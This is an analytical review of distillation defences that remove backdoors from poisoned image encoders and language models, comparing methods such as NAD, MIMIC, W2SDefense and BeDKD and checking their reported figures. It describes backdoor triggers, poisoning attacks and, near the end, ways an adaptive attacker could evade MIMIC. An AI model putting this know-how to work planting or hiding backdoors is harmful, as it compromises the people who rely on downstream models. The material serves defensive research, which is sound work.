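Suppose a layer has two channels and divides an image into three regions. The teacher's activations are 3, 0, 1 in the first channel and 0, 1, 1 in the second. Squaring them and adding across channels gives the map 9, 1, 2, and dividing the map by its length gives about 0.97, 0.11, 0.22. A student with the map 2, 1, 9 concentrates on the wrong region, and after the same division its distance from the teacher is about 1.07. A student whose activations are all twice the teacher's has a distance of zero, because the division removes the overall scale.

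Swapping the student's two channels also leaves the distance at zero. This may help a student that starts from new weights, since it can arrange its channels in its own way. But a downstream classifier takes the channels themselves as input. If the attention loss is the only term, the student can match every map and still output its features in a different order from the teacher, so a classifier already in use might stop working. Han and colleagues' results would not show this problem, because they trained all their classifiers after the repair.

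### Six losses

The averages in this table cover both attacks and all three tasks.

| Loss | What it compares | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| FitNets | Final features | 69.5% | 13.9% |
| CC | Final features | 64.8% | 15.8% |
| AFD | Attention | 49.2% | 11.2% |
| ATD | Attention | 69.5% | 12.1% |
| SP | Layers | 62.8% | 14.3% |
| KD | Layers | 64.4% | 17.3% |

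ATD lowers ASR to 12.07 per cent and loses 4.88 points of accuracy. FitNets, which simply compares feature vectors, lowers ASR to 13.93 per cent and loses 4.92 points. The 1.86-point gap in ASR is weak evidence that ATD is better, because the instability on SVHN alone could move a six-result average by 3 points. A defender who needs existing classifiers to keep working could reasonably choose FitNets.

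AFD had the lowest ASR but ruined the encoder. Against SSL-Backdoor, its accuracy on traffic signs was 12.88 per cent and its ASR was 0.20, presumably because a classifier that recognises so little also seldom predicts the target class. Han and colleagues suggest that AFD concentrates on the neurons that matter most for the features, and that the backdoor makes those neurons hard to identify. They also report that attention losses have a lower average ASR than the other two kinds of loss. That average includes AFD, so the damage to its encoder presumably accounts for part of the difference.

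Repeating the whole procedure didn't help either. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired student to make a new teacher, then distilled again. On traffic signs the ASR did not fall further, and in some cases it rose by about 5 points. They suspect that repeated training on the same few images makes the teacher overfit.

More clean images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR). As the clean set grew from 1 to 6 per cent of the training data, accuracy on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB rose from 66.2 to 74.33 per cent. ASR was lowest at 1 per cent for STL10, 4 per cent for GTSRB and 5 per cent for SVHN.

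### Larger networks and other training methods

Han and colleagues also poisoned two deeper networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, with BadEncoder. This test appears to use a fine-tuned teacher and a student that starts from the poisoned encoder, rather than the setup they recommend, because the repaired ResNet-18 figures are identical to those for that combination on STL10.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
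|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.78% | 71.92% | 99.76% | 24.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.41% | 70.36% | 99.86% | 10.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.71% | 72.41% | 99.99% | 12.27% |

The deeper encoders ended close to the clean encoder's 10.38 per cent, even though their students started out poisoned. If that result holds up, the warning against a poisoned start may apply mainly to small networks. Han and colleagues attribute the result to the number of layers, since a loss with one term per layer constrains a deeper network at more points. But all three designs have four groups of blocks, so if the program computes one attention map per group, as Li and colleagues' does, the loss has the same number of terms for all three.

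The researchers didn't test the defence on vision transformers, the other common design for image encoders. When they applied BadEncoder to one, accuracy fell below 30 per cent, which left no working encoder to repair.

Han and colleagues list pre-training algorithms among the conditions they vary, but they report robustness tests only for trigger size and architecture. Their results therefore show how these repairs work on SimCLR encoders, not whether the same teacher and student would be best for MoCo, BYOL or CLIP.

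### The headline figure

The paper's abstract reports that distillation reduces the attack success rate from 80.87 to 27.51 per cent, with a 6.35-point drop in accuracy. The first version, *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (2024), has the same three numbers. The figures from before and after distillation do not cover the same attacks.

The starting figure averages BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, and it includes a misprint. One table gives the average undefended ASR for BadEncoder as 99.73 per cent, which is the STL10 result alone. The three tasks average 99.17:

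$$\frac{99.73 + 62.01}{2} = 80.87, \qquad \frac{99.17 + 62.01}{2} = 80.59$$

The final figure covers BadEncoder only, with the fine-tuned teacher and the poisoned start:

$$\frac{6.44 + 51.71 + 24.37}{3} = 27.51$$

The paper's table of students lists this average as 27.50, rounded down. The 6.35-point loss of accuracy also covers only BadEncoder. The comparisons below are like for like.

| Comparison | ASR before | ASR after | Loss of accuracy |
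|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 80.87% | 27.51% | 6.35 points |
| BadEncoder, poisoned start | 99.17% | 27.50% | 6.35 points |
| Both attacks, poisoned start | 80.59% | 18.4% | 4.2 points |
| Both attacks, recommended setup | 80.59% | 12.07% | 4.88 points |

The error makes the defence look weaker than it was. Against BadEncoder, ASR fell by almost 72 points, but the abstract implies a fall of 53. The abstract also describes the student that the paper later advises against.

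Han and colleagues were harsher in the MIMIC paper, writing that the earlier study had failed to find a feasible way to remove backdoors to a secure level while keeping the encoder's performance. Their criticism on security seems too severe for the recommended setup. Against BadEncoder, that setup left an attack success rate about 2 points above the clean encoder's on traffic signs and STL10, and 9 points below it on SVHN. Their criticism on performance is easier to defend, because the same repair lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

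## Where does a clean teacher come from, and how clean must it be?

To get a teacher, a defender can fine-tune a copy of the poisoned encoder, train a separate and usually smaller model on trusted data, or download an encoder from another publisher. None of these teachers is certain to be free of backdoors. A teacher with a backdoor can often still be useful, because in most repairs it processes only clean inputs, and its features for those inputs can be sound.

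### Three sources

| Source | What the defender must trust | Main cost | What the student may inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | The clean set | A short training run | Remains of the original backdoor and any errors from fine-tuning |
| Smaller separate model | Its training data and any published weights it starts from | Enough trusted data to train a useful model | Weaker features |
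| Public encoder | The publisher, its data and the download site | Learning a map between two feature spaces | Errors on unfamiliar images, and possibly a different backdoor |

The fine-tuned copy is the usual choice for encoders because it is quick to make and its features are already comparable with the student's. It still depends on the clean set containing no poisoned samples. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a distillation defence with partly contaminated data from the downstream task and concluded that the backdoor could pass to the student through the features of the contaminated samples.

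A separate teacher model usually depends on other people's work. A few thousand trusted images are too few to train a strong encoder from scratch, so the defender will probably fine-tune published weights. The trusted data then cover only the last stage of training.

Research on defences often assumes that public encoders are clean. *DEFUSE* (2026), for instance, allows the defender to use DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised image encoder, when examining a suspect one. This is reasonable if the suspect encoder is a reposted copy and DINOv2 comes directly from Meta. But an official source doesn't guarantee a clean encoder, as the trigger pattern recovered from OpenCLIP showed.

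### Why repair the poisoned encoder at all?

A defender who already has a good clean encoder could build their classifiers on it and delete the poisoned one. This seems to be a decisive objection to distillation for someone who has just downloaded a general-purpose image encoder and can easily choose another. A defender whose only teacher is a fine-tuned copy has no good clean encoder to switch to, although the copy itself is sometimes good enough to deploy.

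Repair can also make sense when the clean teacher is smaller or weaker. A hospital might have a poisoned encoder that an outside company trained on millions of X-rays, and a clean public encoder trained on everyday photographs. Repair is worthwhile only if the repaired encoder still performs better on X-rays than the public one. The hospital can check this before any attack, because measuring clean accuracy doesn't require the trigger. But the more closely the student matches a weak teacher, the less of its own advantage it keeps.

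The other reason to repair the poisoned encoder rather than replace it is that existing classifiers may depend on its features. If a company has sold forty classifiers built on that encoder, replacing it with DINOv2 would break all of them. A repair that leaves the clean features in place would fix them without new labels or retraining. This reason no longer applies if retraining is easy or if the repair changes the feature space anyway.

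### Comparing features from different encoders

Two encoders can give images different features but the same similarities to each other. Suppose one encoder gives three images the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and another gives them (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The second encoder has only swapped the two numbers, so the similarity between any two images is the same in both. But comparing the first image's features across the two encoders gives a cosine similarity of 0, as if the encoders had nothing in common.

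Contrastive training doesn't settle which arrangement an encoder ends up with. Its loss depends on similarities between images, and for any rotation R,

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v$$

so rotating every vector leaves the loss unchanged. Random starting weights largely decide the outcome. The vectors may also differ in length, with 512 numbers from a ResNet-18 and 768 from the base version of DINOv2.

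The defender therefore has to learn a map from one space to the other. The simplest is linear, fitted on clean images before the repair begins:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert W f_T(x_i) + b - f_S(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

With 768 teacher features, each output of the map has 769 adjustable parameters. If the clean set has only 500 images, the map can usually fit them perfectly even when the two encoders' features are unrelated, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the encoders are similar. A defender with so few images would need to restrict the map or find more unlabelled data.

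Training the map and the student together could cause the collapse that clean matching is supposed to prevent. W could shrink to zero while the student outputs b for every image, which would make the matching loss zero. Freezing the map before the repair rules this out and keeps the student in its original feature space, so existing classifiers can still use it.

A useful map can exist only if the encoders share structure. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with ImageNet images in eight independently trained models, including DINOv2, CLIP and a multimodal language model. It used CKNNA, a score that compares which images each encoder places near one another and so doesn't need a common feature space. The paper describes the agreement among the models as "substantial". The same architectures scored below 0.01 with random weights, and training raised agreement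 by a factor of 30 to 100.

The random-weight comparison shows that the agreement comes from training, but the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the agreement is, since 50 times 0.005 is only 0.25. Chen and colleagues later reconstructed one encoder's features with help from four clean reference encoders, and the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.683, presumably to the originals. Their map was far more complex than a linear one, with a three-layer network for each encoder followed by a 12-layer transformer. They used it to screen and correct inputs, and did not test distillation. Their results make a public teacher plausible for large encoders, but a small ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 may share less structure with DINOv2.

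### A small teacher for a large language model

The clearest test of a small, separate teacher comes from language models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, used BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, to repair poisoned models with 7 or 8 billion. Their method, W2SDefense, works as follows:

1. The defender downloads BERT from its official repository and adds a linear layer that expands its features to the student's size. For the student LLaMA3-8B, that means from 768 numbers to 4,096.
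2. The defender trains the whole teacher, including the new layer, on clean labelled text and then freezes it.
3. The student trains on the same text with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains smaller matrices added to them.

The student's loss has three terms:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{labels}} + \beta\, L_{\text{probabilities}} + \gamma\, \lVert h_S - h_T \rVert^2$$

The first penalises wrong labels, the second compares the two models' class probabilities, and the third compares their final features h.

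Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on film reviews (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and news articles (AG's News). The triggers were the letters "mn", a fixed sentence about a 3D movie, and a particular sentence structure. The table averages the results for three students, LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. "LoRA only" means training on the clean text without a teacher.

| Task | Trigger | ASR, LoRA only | ASR, W2SDefense | Accuracy, LoRA only | Accuracy, W2SDefense |
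|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Letters | 97.5% | 5.2% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 91.1% | 10.2% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| SST-2 | Structure | 19.8% | 15.7% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| CR | Letters | 95.4% | 5.8% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CR | Sentence | 94.0% | 11.2% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| CR | Structure | 20.3% | 13.5% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| AG's News | Letters | 93.4% | 7.7% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| AG's News | Sentence | 93.9% | 16.6% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
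| AG's News | Structure | 89.2% | 33.6% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The defence worked well against letter triggers but less well against sentence-structure triggers, which still succeeded in a third of attacks on AG's News. GPT-2, another small model, also worked as a teacher. With it, the attack success rates for letter triggers on SST-2 were 0, 4.40 and 4.62 per cent in the three students.

Comparing features accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). The next table shows ASR for the sentence trigger on SST-2 with parts of the loss left out.

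| Loss terms | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Labels and probabilities | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Labels and features | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

These results seem to conflict with the argument that matching on clean inputs barely changes a poisoned student, since the students started out poisoned and all the training text was clean. The explanation may be that BERT's expanded features, unlike a fine-tuned copy's, have no particular relation to LLaMA3's. The matching loss therefore starts large, and LLaMA3 has to rebuild its final features, which may destroy the backdoor's route to the output. The other two terms don't require this, because the student can produce the right labels from its old features.

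LoRA also had room to make large changes. The added matrices had a rank of 512, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, they have a quarter as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself. If this explanation is right, a poisoned BERT could do nearly as well as a clean one when the text contains no triggers. An experiment with a poisoned teacher would test this.

Rebuilding the features would be a serious drawback if classifiers already use the encoder. Closely matching the teacher's features could also waste much of a large student's capacity, because expanding 768 numbers to 4,096 adds no information. W2SDefense avoids the worst of this by also training on labels, but someone repairing an encoder usually doesn't have them.

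Comparing the repaired large models with clean BERT classifiers from another study gives a rough idea of whether the repair was worthwhile. *BeDKD* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BERT classifiers were 91.97 per cent accurate on SST-2 and 93.96 per cent on AG's News. The repaired models were about 4 points better on SST-2, so repair had a clear benefit there. On AG's News they were about 2 points worse, and a defender might simply have used BERT. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues trained on only 8,000 news articles and the BERT classifiers may have had more.

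### Repair with less clean data

Wu and colleagues object that W2SDefense needs too much clean text. Their own method, BeDKD, normally uses 320 clean labelled texts per class, or 640 for a two-class task, but it needs access to the poisoned training set. Its teacher is the poisoned model itself, frozen, and the student starts as an exact copy of it.

The method first finds some poisoned texts. To do this, it makes another copy of the poisoned model and trains it on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while a matching loss limits how far the copy moves from the original. This changes the copy's predictions on ordinary text, but much less on triggered text. The method then runs both models on the training set and calculates the average difference in class probabilities for each text. If the original gives two classes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the copy gives them 0.20 and 0.80,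 the difference is 0.75 and the text is probably clean. If one model gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.97 and 0.03, the difference is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the method marks the text as poisoned.

The repair uses only 32 of the marked texts. Training alternates between these and the clean texts, using

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \lambda L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{match}}, \qquad L_{\text{poisoned}} = -\big(\lambda L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{match}}\big)$$

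with λ at 0.3. The student therefore moves towards the teacher on clean text and away from both the teacher and the attacker's label on poisoned text.

Wu and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on SST-2, AG's News and OLID, a collection of posts labelled for offensive language. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ASR, in per cent, averaged over six attacks.

| Task | No defence | W2SDefense | BeDKD |
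|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.0 / 95.9 | 90.6 / 27.3 | 90.5 / 1.8 |
| OLID | 80.2 / 97.8 | 79.6 / 17.6 | 82.1 / 1.3 |
| AG's News | 93.6 / 99.2 | 94.0 / 3.3 | 93.6 / 0.8 |

BeDKD was also faster, taking 232 seconds on SST-2 compared with more than 4,000 for W2SDefense. But BeDKD trained on real examples of the trigger, which W2SDefense didn't have, so the results don't show that a poisoned teacher is better than a clean one.

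With 80 clean texts per class instead of 320, the average ASR on SST-2 was still below 1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 90.5 to 87.6 per cent. The smaller clean set therefore preserved clean behaviour less well but did not weaken backdoor removal, which relied on the poisoned texts.

On SST-2, the average attack success rate was 92.91 per cent after ordinary distillation from the same poisoned teacher on clean text, compared with 66.53 per cent after fine-tuning without a teacher. This suggests that a nearly identical teacher can make it harder for the student to lose its backdoor.

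Someone repairing a downloaded encoder can't use BeDKD as it stands, because they have neither labels nor the poisoned training set. They would have to make their own poisoned examples with a recovered trigger, much as SSLDefender does.

### How clean is clean enough?

BeDKD's success suggests that accurate outputs on clean inputs matter more in a teacher than the absence of a backdoor, provided that another part of the loss removes the backdoor from the student. In SSLDefender, the unlearning term does this, so the poisoned encoder itself could in principle be the teacher. Against BadEncoder, it might be a better teacher than a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning on a few images can damage clean features that the attack preserved. It would be a poor teacher if heavy poisoning had distorted its outputs on clean inputs.

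A backdoor in the teacher becomes dangerous if the supposedly clean set contains triggered images. The teacher maps those images to the target-class feature vector, and the matching loss trains the student to do the same. A defender who is less sure that the data is clean should therefore require a cleaner teacher.

A backdoor in a trusted model also matters when the model has to process suspicious inputs, as the four reference encoders do in Chen and colleagues' screening method. In their tests, the attack success rate stayed at zero when any one of the encoders other than SigLIP2 was compromised. Compromising only SigLIP2 raised it to 25.7 per cent, and compromising all four raised it to 100 per cent.

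Several untrusted teachers may be useful together. In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) poisoned seven image classifiers with different triggers but the same target class. They trained an intermediate teacher on the classifiers' averaged outputs and some clean labelled images (about 4,000 for CIFAR10), then distilled that teacher into a smaller student. ASR fell to about 2.6 per cent on CIFAR10. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it fell to about 0.1 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent when the outputs were averaged without distillation.

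The averaging helps because a trigger that activates one classifier usually has less effect on the others. Classifier outputs are straightforward to average because the same output stands for "cat" in all seven. The features of seven separately trained encoders don't share meanings in this way, so a defender would first have to map them into one space.

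## How have other distillation defences for encoders performed?

Distillation defences for encoders grew out of Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a 2021 method by Li and colleagues for repairing classifiers trained with labels. Researchers who adapted it to encoders had no labels to use, and they differed in what they used instead and in whether the student kept the poisoned weights.

### Neural Attention Distillation

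NAD fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned classifier, then uses that copy as the teacher and the poisoned classifier as the student. In the main tests, the defender had 5 per cent of the training data, with labels, and trained the student for ten epochs.

At three depths in the network, the program compares the teacher's and student's attention maps with the loss L_att given earlier. NAD adds a term for labels. For an image x with label y, the total loss is

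$$L = L_{\text{labels}}\big(f_S(x),\, y\big) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{3} L_{\text{att}}^l$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and β sets the weight of the attention loss.

Each map is the sum of the squared activations across a layer's channels. Li and colleagues also tried averaging over the channels, and report that the squared sum worked best overall. Averaging the squares should work equally well, because dividing each map by its length removes the difference between a sum and an average, so any gap between those two versions was probably due to chance.

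The attack success rate (ASR) after NAD averaged 7.22 per cent but varied widely between attacks. It was 2.52 per cent for an attack that uses a striped pattern as its trigger, but fine-tuning alone had already lowered that attack's ASR to 9.18 per cent. NAD made the biggest difference against an attack that leaves all the training labels unchanged, where the ASR was 75.08 per cent after fine-tuning and 9.18 per cent after NAD. The worst result was 19.63 per cent, for the Trojan attack.

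NAD also needed a reasonable amount of clean data. With 1 per cent of the training set, the average attack success rate was 35.93 per cent. With 20 per cent, the rate was close to zero, but fine-tuning alone was only about 10 points worse.

### Why did NAD work?

Li and colleagues argue that attention maps can correct backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate, because a map adds up all the channels and so those neurons still receive gradient information. The formula doesn't support this for a neuron whose output is exactly zero. The map contains the square of each activation F, and the derivative of F² is 2F, so an inactive neuron gets no update and a faintly active one gets only a small one.

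More convincingly, they also suggest that some of the images altered during training may resemble triggered ones, such as those with BadNets' black-and-white checkerboard. The program shifts images, fills the gaps with black, and blanks out small squares. Since the altered images keep their correct labels, training on them would make the model unlearn part of the backdoor.

Labels also helped NAD work with poor teachers. In one test against BadNets, Li and colleagues trained five teachers from scratch on the clean 5 per cent. The teachers were 61 to 65 per cent accurate, but their students reached 74 to 80 per cent, with ASRs below 5 per cent. Besides the teacher, the students had the correct labels and their own original weights to draw on. Without labels, a student encoder has only the teacher and its original weights, which contain the backdoor.

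Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack they face. The researchers suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This rule needs only clean labelled images, but it relies on a larger β always lowering the ASR, as it did in their tests.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a later method for labelled classifiers in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*. They found that Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) still left a significant attack success rate. Their method also compares how the attention maps within each network relate to one another. In the best case, they report an attack success rate 94.85 per cent lower than NAD's.

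### Distilling a poisoned encoder without labels

Saha and colleagues proposed a distillation defence in the same paper as their SSL-Backdoor attack, based on a 2020 defence for supervised classifiers by Kota Yoshida and Takeshi Fujino. The teacher is the poisoned encoder, without any fine-tuning. Saha and colleagues expect that the student won't learn to associate the trigger with the target class because it never sees the trigger. They don't state the student's starting weights, but their reasoning makes sense only if the student starts without the backdoor.

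The student learns through CompRess, the comparison with anchor images described earlier. Suppose there are three anchors, and an image's similarities to them give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the teacher and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the student. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

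It would be zero if the probabilities were the same. Both networks use the teacher's features for the anchors, so the student can't rotate its feature space and still match the teacher.

Saha and colleagues tested the defence on MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100. They poisoned 1 per cent of the training images, twice the proportion in their main attack. The table shows how many validation images the downstream classifier wrongly assigned to the target class, with and without the trigger. The counts are averages over several pairs of trigger and target.

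| Clean data for distillation | Accuracy | False positives, no trigger | False positives, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.1% | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| 25% (about 32,000 images) | 44.6% | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| 10% (about 13,000 images) | 38.3% | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| 5% (about 6,000 images) | 32.1% | 41.0 | 53.7 |

The trigger added about 1,657 false positives before the defence. After distillation it added 3 with the largest clean set and 13 with the smallest. Most of the remaining errors were therefore ones the classifier also made on clean images.

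These results suggest that a student can learn from a poisoned teacher without acquiring much of its backdoor. But accuracy fell by 5.5 points with 25 per cent of the data and by 18 points with 5 per cent.

A defender with 32,000 clean images could also avoid the backdoor by training a new encoder on those images alone. Saha and colleagues don't report how accurate such an encoder would be, so their results don't show how much the poisoned teacher contributed. They also tested the defence only against their own attack.

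### NAD on encoders

Zhang and colleagues report that Bie and colleagues adapted NAD for encoders, and they describe the result as highly effective against BadEncoder. They also criticise the work for concentrating on attacks from supervised learning and overlooking existing attacks on self-supervised encoders.

Zhang and colleagues had no code for this defence, so they rebuilt it from NAD to compare it with SSLDefender, and the figures they give are for the rebuilt version. Adapting NAD to an encoder requires replacing or dropping the loss term that uses labels, and two teams could reasonably do this differently. A poor result for the rebuilt version is therefore weak evidence against the original.

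Han and colleagues made another adaptation of NAD as a baseline for their own method, MIMIC. They tested it on six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task. The table compares its averages with those for fine-tuning alone.

| Attack | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR | Adapted NAD: accuracy | Adapted NAD: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 68.17% | 17.54% | 71.48% | 18.69% |
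| SSL-Backdoor | 70.37% | 16.94% | 70.78% | 17.31% |

Distillation recovered some accuracy but did not lower the average ASR. On Li and colleagues' supervised classifiers, it had lowered the ASR by 30 points more than fine-tuning did. Han and colleagues attribute the unchanged ASR to the fine-tuned teacher, which had kept part of the backdoor. The lack of labels is an equally plausible cause, since much of the unlearning in the original NAD may have come from training on labels.

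### How MIMIC works

MIMIC avoids fine-tuning by distilling the poisoned encoder into a student with random weights. The main tests used a clean set of 2,000 images, or 4 per cent of CIFAR10.

In the first stage, the program decides how closely the student should match each layer of the teacher:

1. It runs the clean images through the teacher and records each layer's output along with the final features.
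2. For each layer l, it trains a MINE estimator, the small network that estimates mutual information, and obtains a value m_l for the information that the layer's output shares with the final features.
3. It converts these values into weights for the layers.

If m̄ is the mean of the estimates and σ their standard deviation, the weight of layer l is

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma}$$

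where α₀ and α₁ are constants. For example, if four layers have estimates of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. With α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Estimates of 2.00, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.02 would give exactly the same weights, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences.

In the second stage, the student trains on the clean images with the loss

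$$L = L_{\cos} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_2 \sum_l \beta_l\, L_{\text{att}}^l$$

The first two terms make up the clone loss. L_cos is the cosine distance between the teacher's and the student's features for the same image. L_contrast is the ordinary contrastive loss, which doesn't involve the teacher. The last term is NAD's comparison of attention maps, with the layer weights from the first stage.

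### Does mutual information locate clean knowledge?

Han and colleagues believe that most clean knowledge is in the last layer. They support this with a theorem that the information a layer shares with the final features Z never decreases with depth. The theorem is true, but it can't show where clean knowledge is. In normal use, an encoder has no randomness, so each layer's output determines the final features. The true mutual information between any layer and Z is therefore H(Z), the entropy of the final features.

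The estimates that Han and colleagues plot do rise with depth, so the rise must come from the estimator. It probably detects a layer's connection to the final features more easily in late layers, which are only a few calculations away from those features. If so, the weights mainly measure how close a layer is to the output.

For triggered images, the estimates stay near zero in every layer, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that clean and poisoned knowledge are separable. But an encoder poisoned with BadEncoder gives nearly the same features to all triggered images, so H(Z) is small and there is little information for any layer to share. A strong backdoor would therefore produce low estimates even if it depended heavily on the last layer.

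The weights still have some use, since Han and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose when they left the weighting out. But they didn't compare it with a simple rule that gives later layers more weight, and such a rule might work just as well.

### What MIMIC achieved

The table gives MIMIC's results against BadEncoder.

| Pre-training data | Downstream task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
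|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 83.37% | 81.33% | 99.09% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 68.71% | 75.32% | 99.02% | 12.31% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 75.98% | 72.22% | 99.73% | 8.86% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 79.54% | 76.71% | 91.24% | 0.75% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 63.29% | 70.75% | 99.93% | 18.05% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.91% | 84.31% | 97.03% | 7.51% |

The average ASR fell from 97.67 to 8.14 per cent. Against SSL-Backdoor, it fell from 50.68 to 9.84 per cent.

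Han and colleagues conclude that MIMIC does not reduce accuracy when used against BadEncoder, since the average rose slightly, from 76.30 to 76.77 per cent. But accuracy rose only on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points on the other four tasks. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in the pre-training data, so accuracy on SVHN may be a poor measure of how well the student learned the teacher's features.

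The drawback of starting again was clearer when Han and colleagues tried MIMIC on classifiers trained with labelled CIFAR10 data. It lowered the attack success rate of three BadNets triggers from 100 per cent to between 0.01 and 5.77 per cent, but accuracy fell by about 6 points each time.

Han and colleagues compared MIMIC with seven other defences that they had adapted to encoders. One of these, MEDIC, also copies the network into an empty student. MEDIC's average ASR was 13.95 per cent against BadEncoder and 10.57 per cent against SSL-Backdoor, the second lowest after MIMIC's. Its accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower than MIMIC's, and MIMIC's main advantage was keeping more of the useful features. The two methods differ in other ways, but the results fit the view that starting with an empty student removes most of the backdoor.

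A defender often can't be sure that an encoder is poisoned, so it matters what MIMIC does to a clean one. Han and colleagues tested this on three downstream tasks and report accuracies after MIMIC of 81.33, 75.32 and 72.22 per cent. These match the figures for the poisoned CIFAR10 encoder in the table above to two decimal places. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a close match, so someone probably copied the figures, and the effect on a clean encoder remains unknown.

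### What happened when parts of MIMIC were missing

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC's components on a CIFAR10 encoder with traffic signs as the downstream task. Removing parts of the clone loss lowered accuracy, and removing the attention loss or the layer weights raised the attack success rate (ASR). With the clone loss alone, the ASR was 69.04 per cent.

That figure is hard to explain. The student started from random weights and trained on clean images, which Han and colleagues say leave the backdoor neurons dormant. It should have had little chance to learn the backdoor, and Saha and colleagues' student models acquired almost none of it from a poisoned teacher. Han and colleagues respond that the clone loss copies the features as a whole, and therefore some of the backdoor, but they don't explain how the backdoor would affect features on clean images.

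Some clean images may partly activate the backdoor, since the trigger is a white square of 10 × 10 pixels and ordinary photographs can contain white areas of that size. Or the square itself may confuse a student trained on so few images, because it covers about a tenth of a CIFAR10 picture. Training the same student from a clean teacher would test this second explanation by showing whether the square still sends images to the target class. Without that test, the result is a reason not to rely on random starting weights alone.

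As the clean set grew from 1 to 5 per cent of the pre-training data, accuracy on STL10 steadily rose and the ASR fell. MIMIC also lowered the ASR when a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. This is surprising, because on those images the teacher outputs target-class features for the student to copy.

### An attacker who knows about MIMIC

An adaptive attacker knows which defence to expect and designs the attack to evade it. Han and colleagues simulated one by adding a term to the attacker's loss that makes clean and poisoned knowledge similar, as measured by mutual information. The attack success rate was only 33.29 per cent before the defence, and MIMIC lowered it to 11.88 per cent.

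They explain that the added term conflicts with the purpose of the attack, which needs to give triggered images different features from clean ones. This shows that one way of evading MIMIC weakens the backdoor, but it is weak evidence that MIMIC can withstand a well-informed attacker, because the attack was already weak. An attacker could give the added term less weight and keep a stronger backdoor. They could also ignore mutual information and try to make the backdoor affect the teacher's outputs on clean images, which the student copies.

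Other researchers have since tested MIMIC with less success. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that it did not reliably remove a backdoor that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder. However, they describe MIMIC as distilling from a clean reference encoder, so the version they tested may differ from the original.

### The designs compared

The table below compares the designs, including three from earlier sections. It omits ASRs because the papers used different networks, attacks and triggers, which would make a ranking misleading. Dashes mark details missing from Zhang and colleagues' account of Bie and colleagues' method.

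| Method | Teacher | Student's starting weights | What the training loss uses | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | Poisoned classifier | Attention maps and correct labels | 5%, labelled |
| Pang and colleagues | Poisoned classifier | Poisoned classifier with about 20% of weights reset | Class probabilities | 5% |
| Saha and colleagues | Poisoned encoder | Not stated, probably random | Similarities to anchor images | 5 to 25% |
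| Bie and colleagues | Probably a fine-tuned copy, as in NAD | Probably the poisoned encoder | – | – |
| Recommended setup, Han and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | Warm-up on the clean set | Attention maps | 5% |
| MIMIC, Han and colleagues | Poisoned encoder | Random | Final features, weighted attention maps and contrastive training | 4% |
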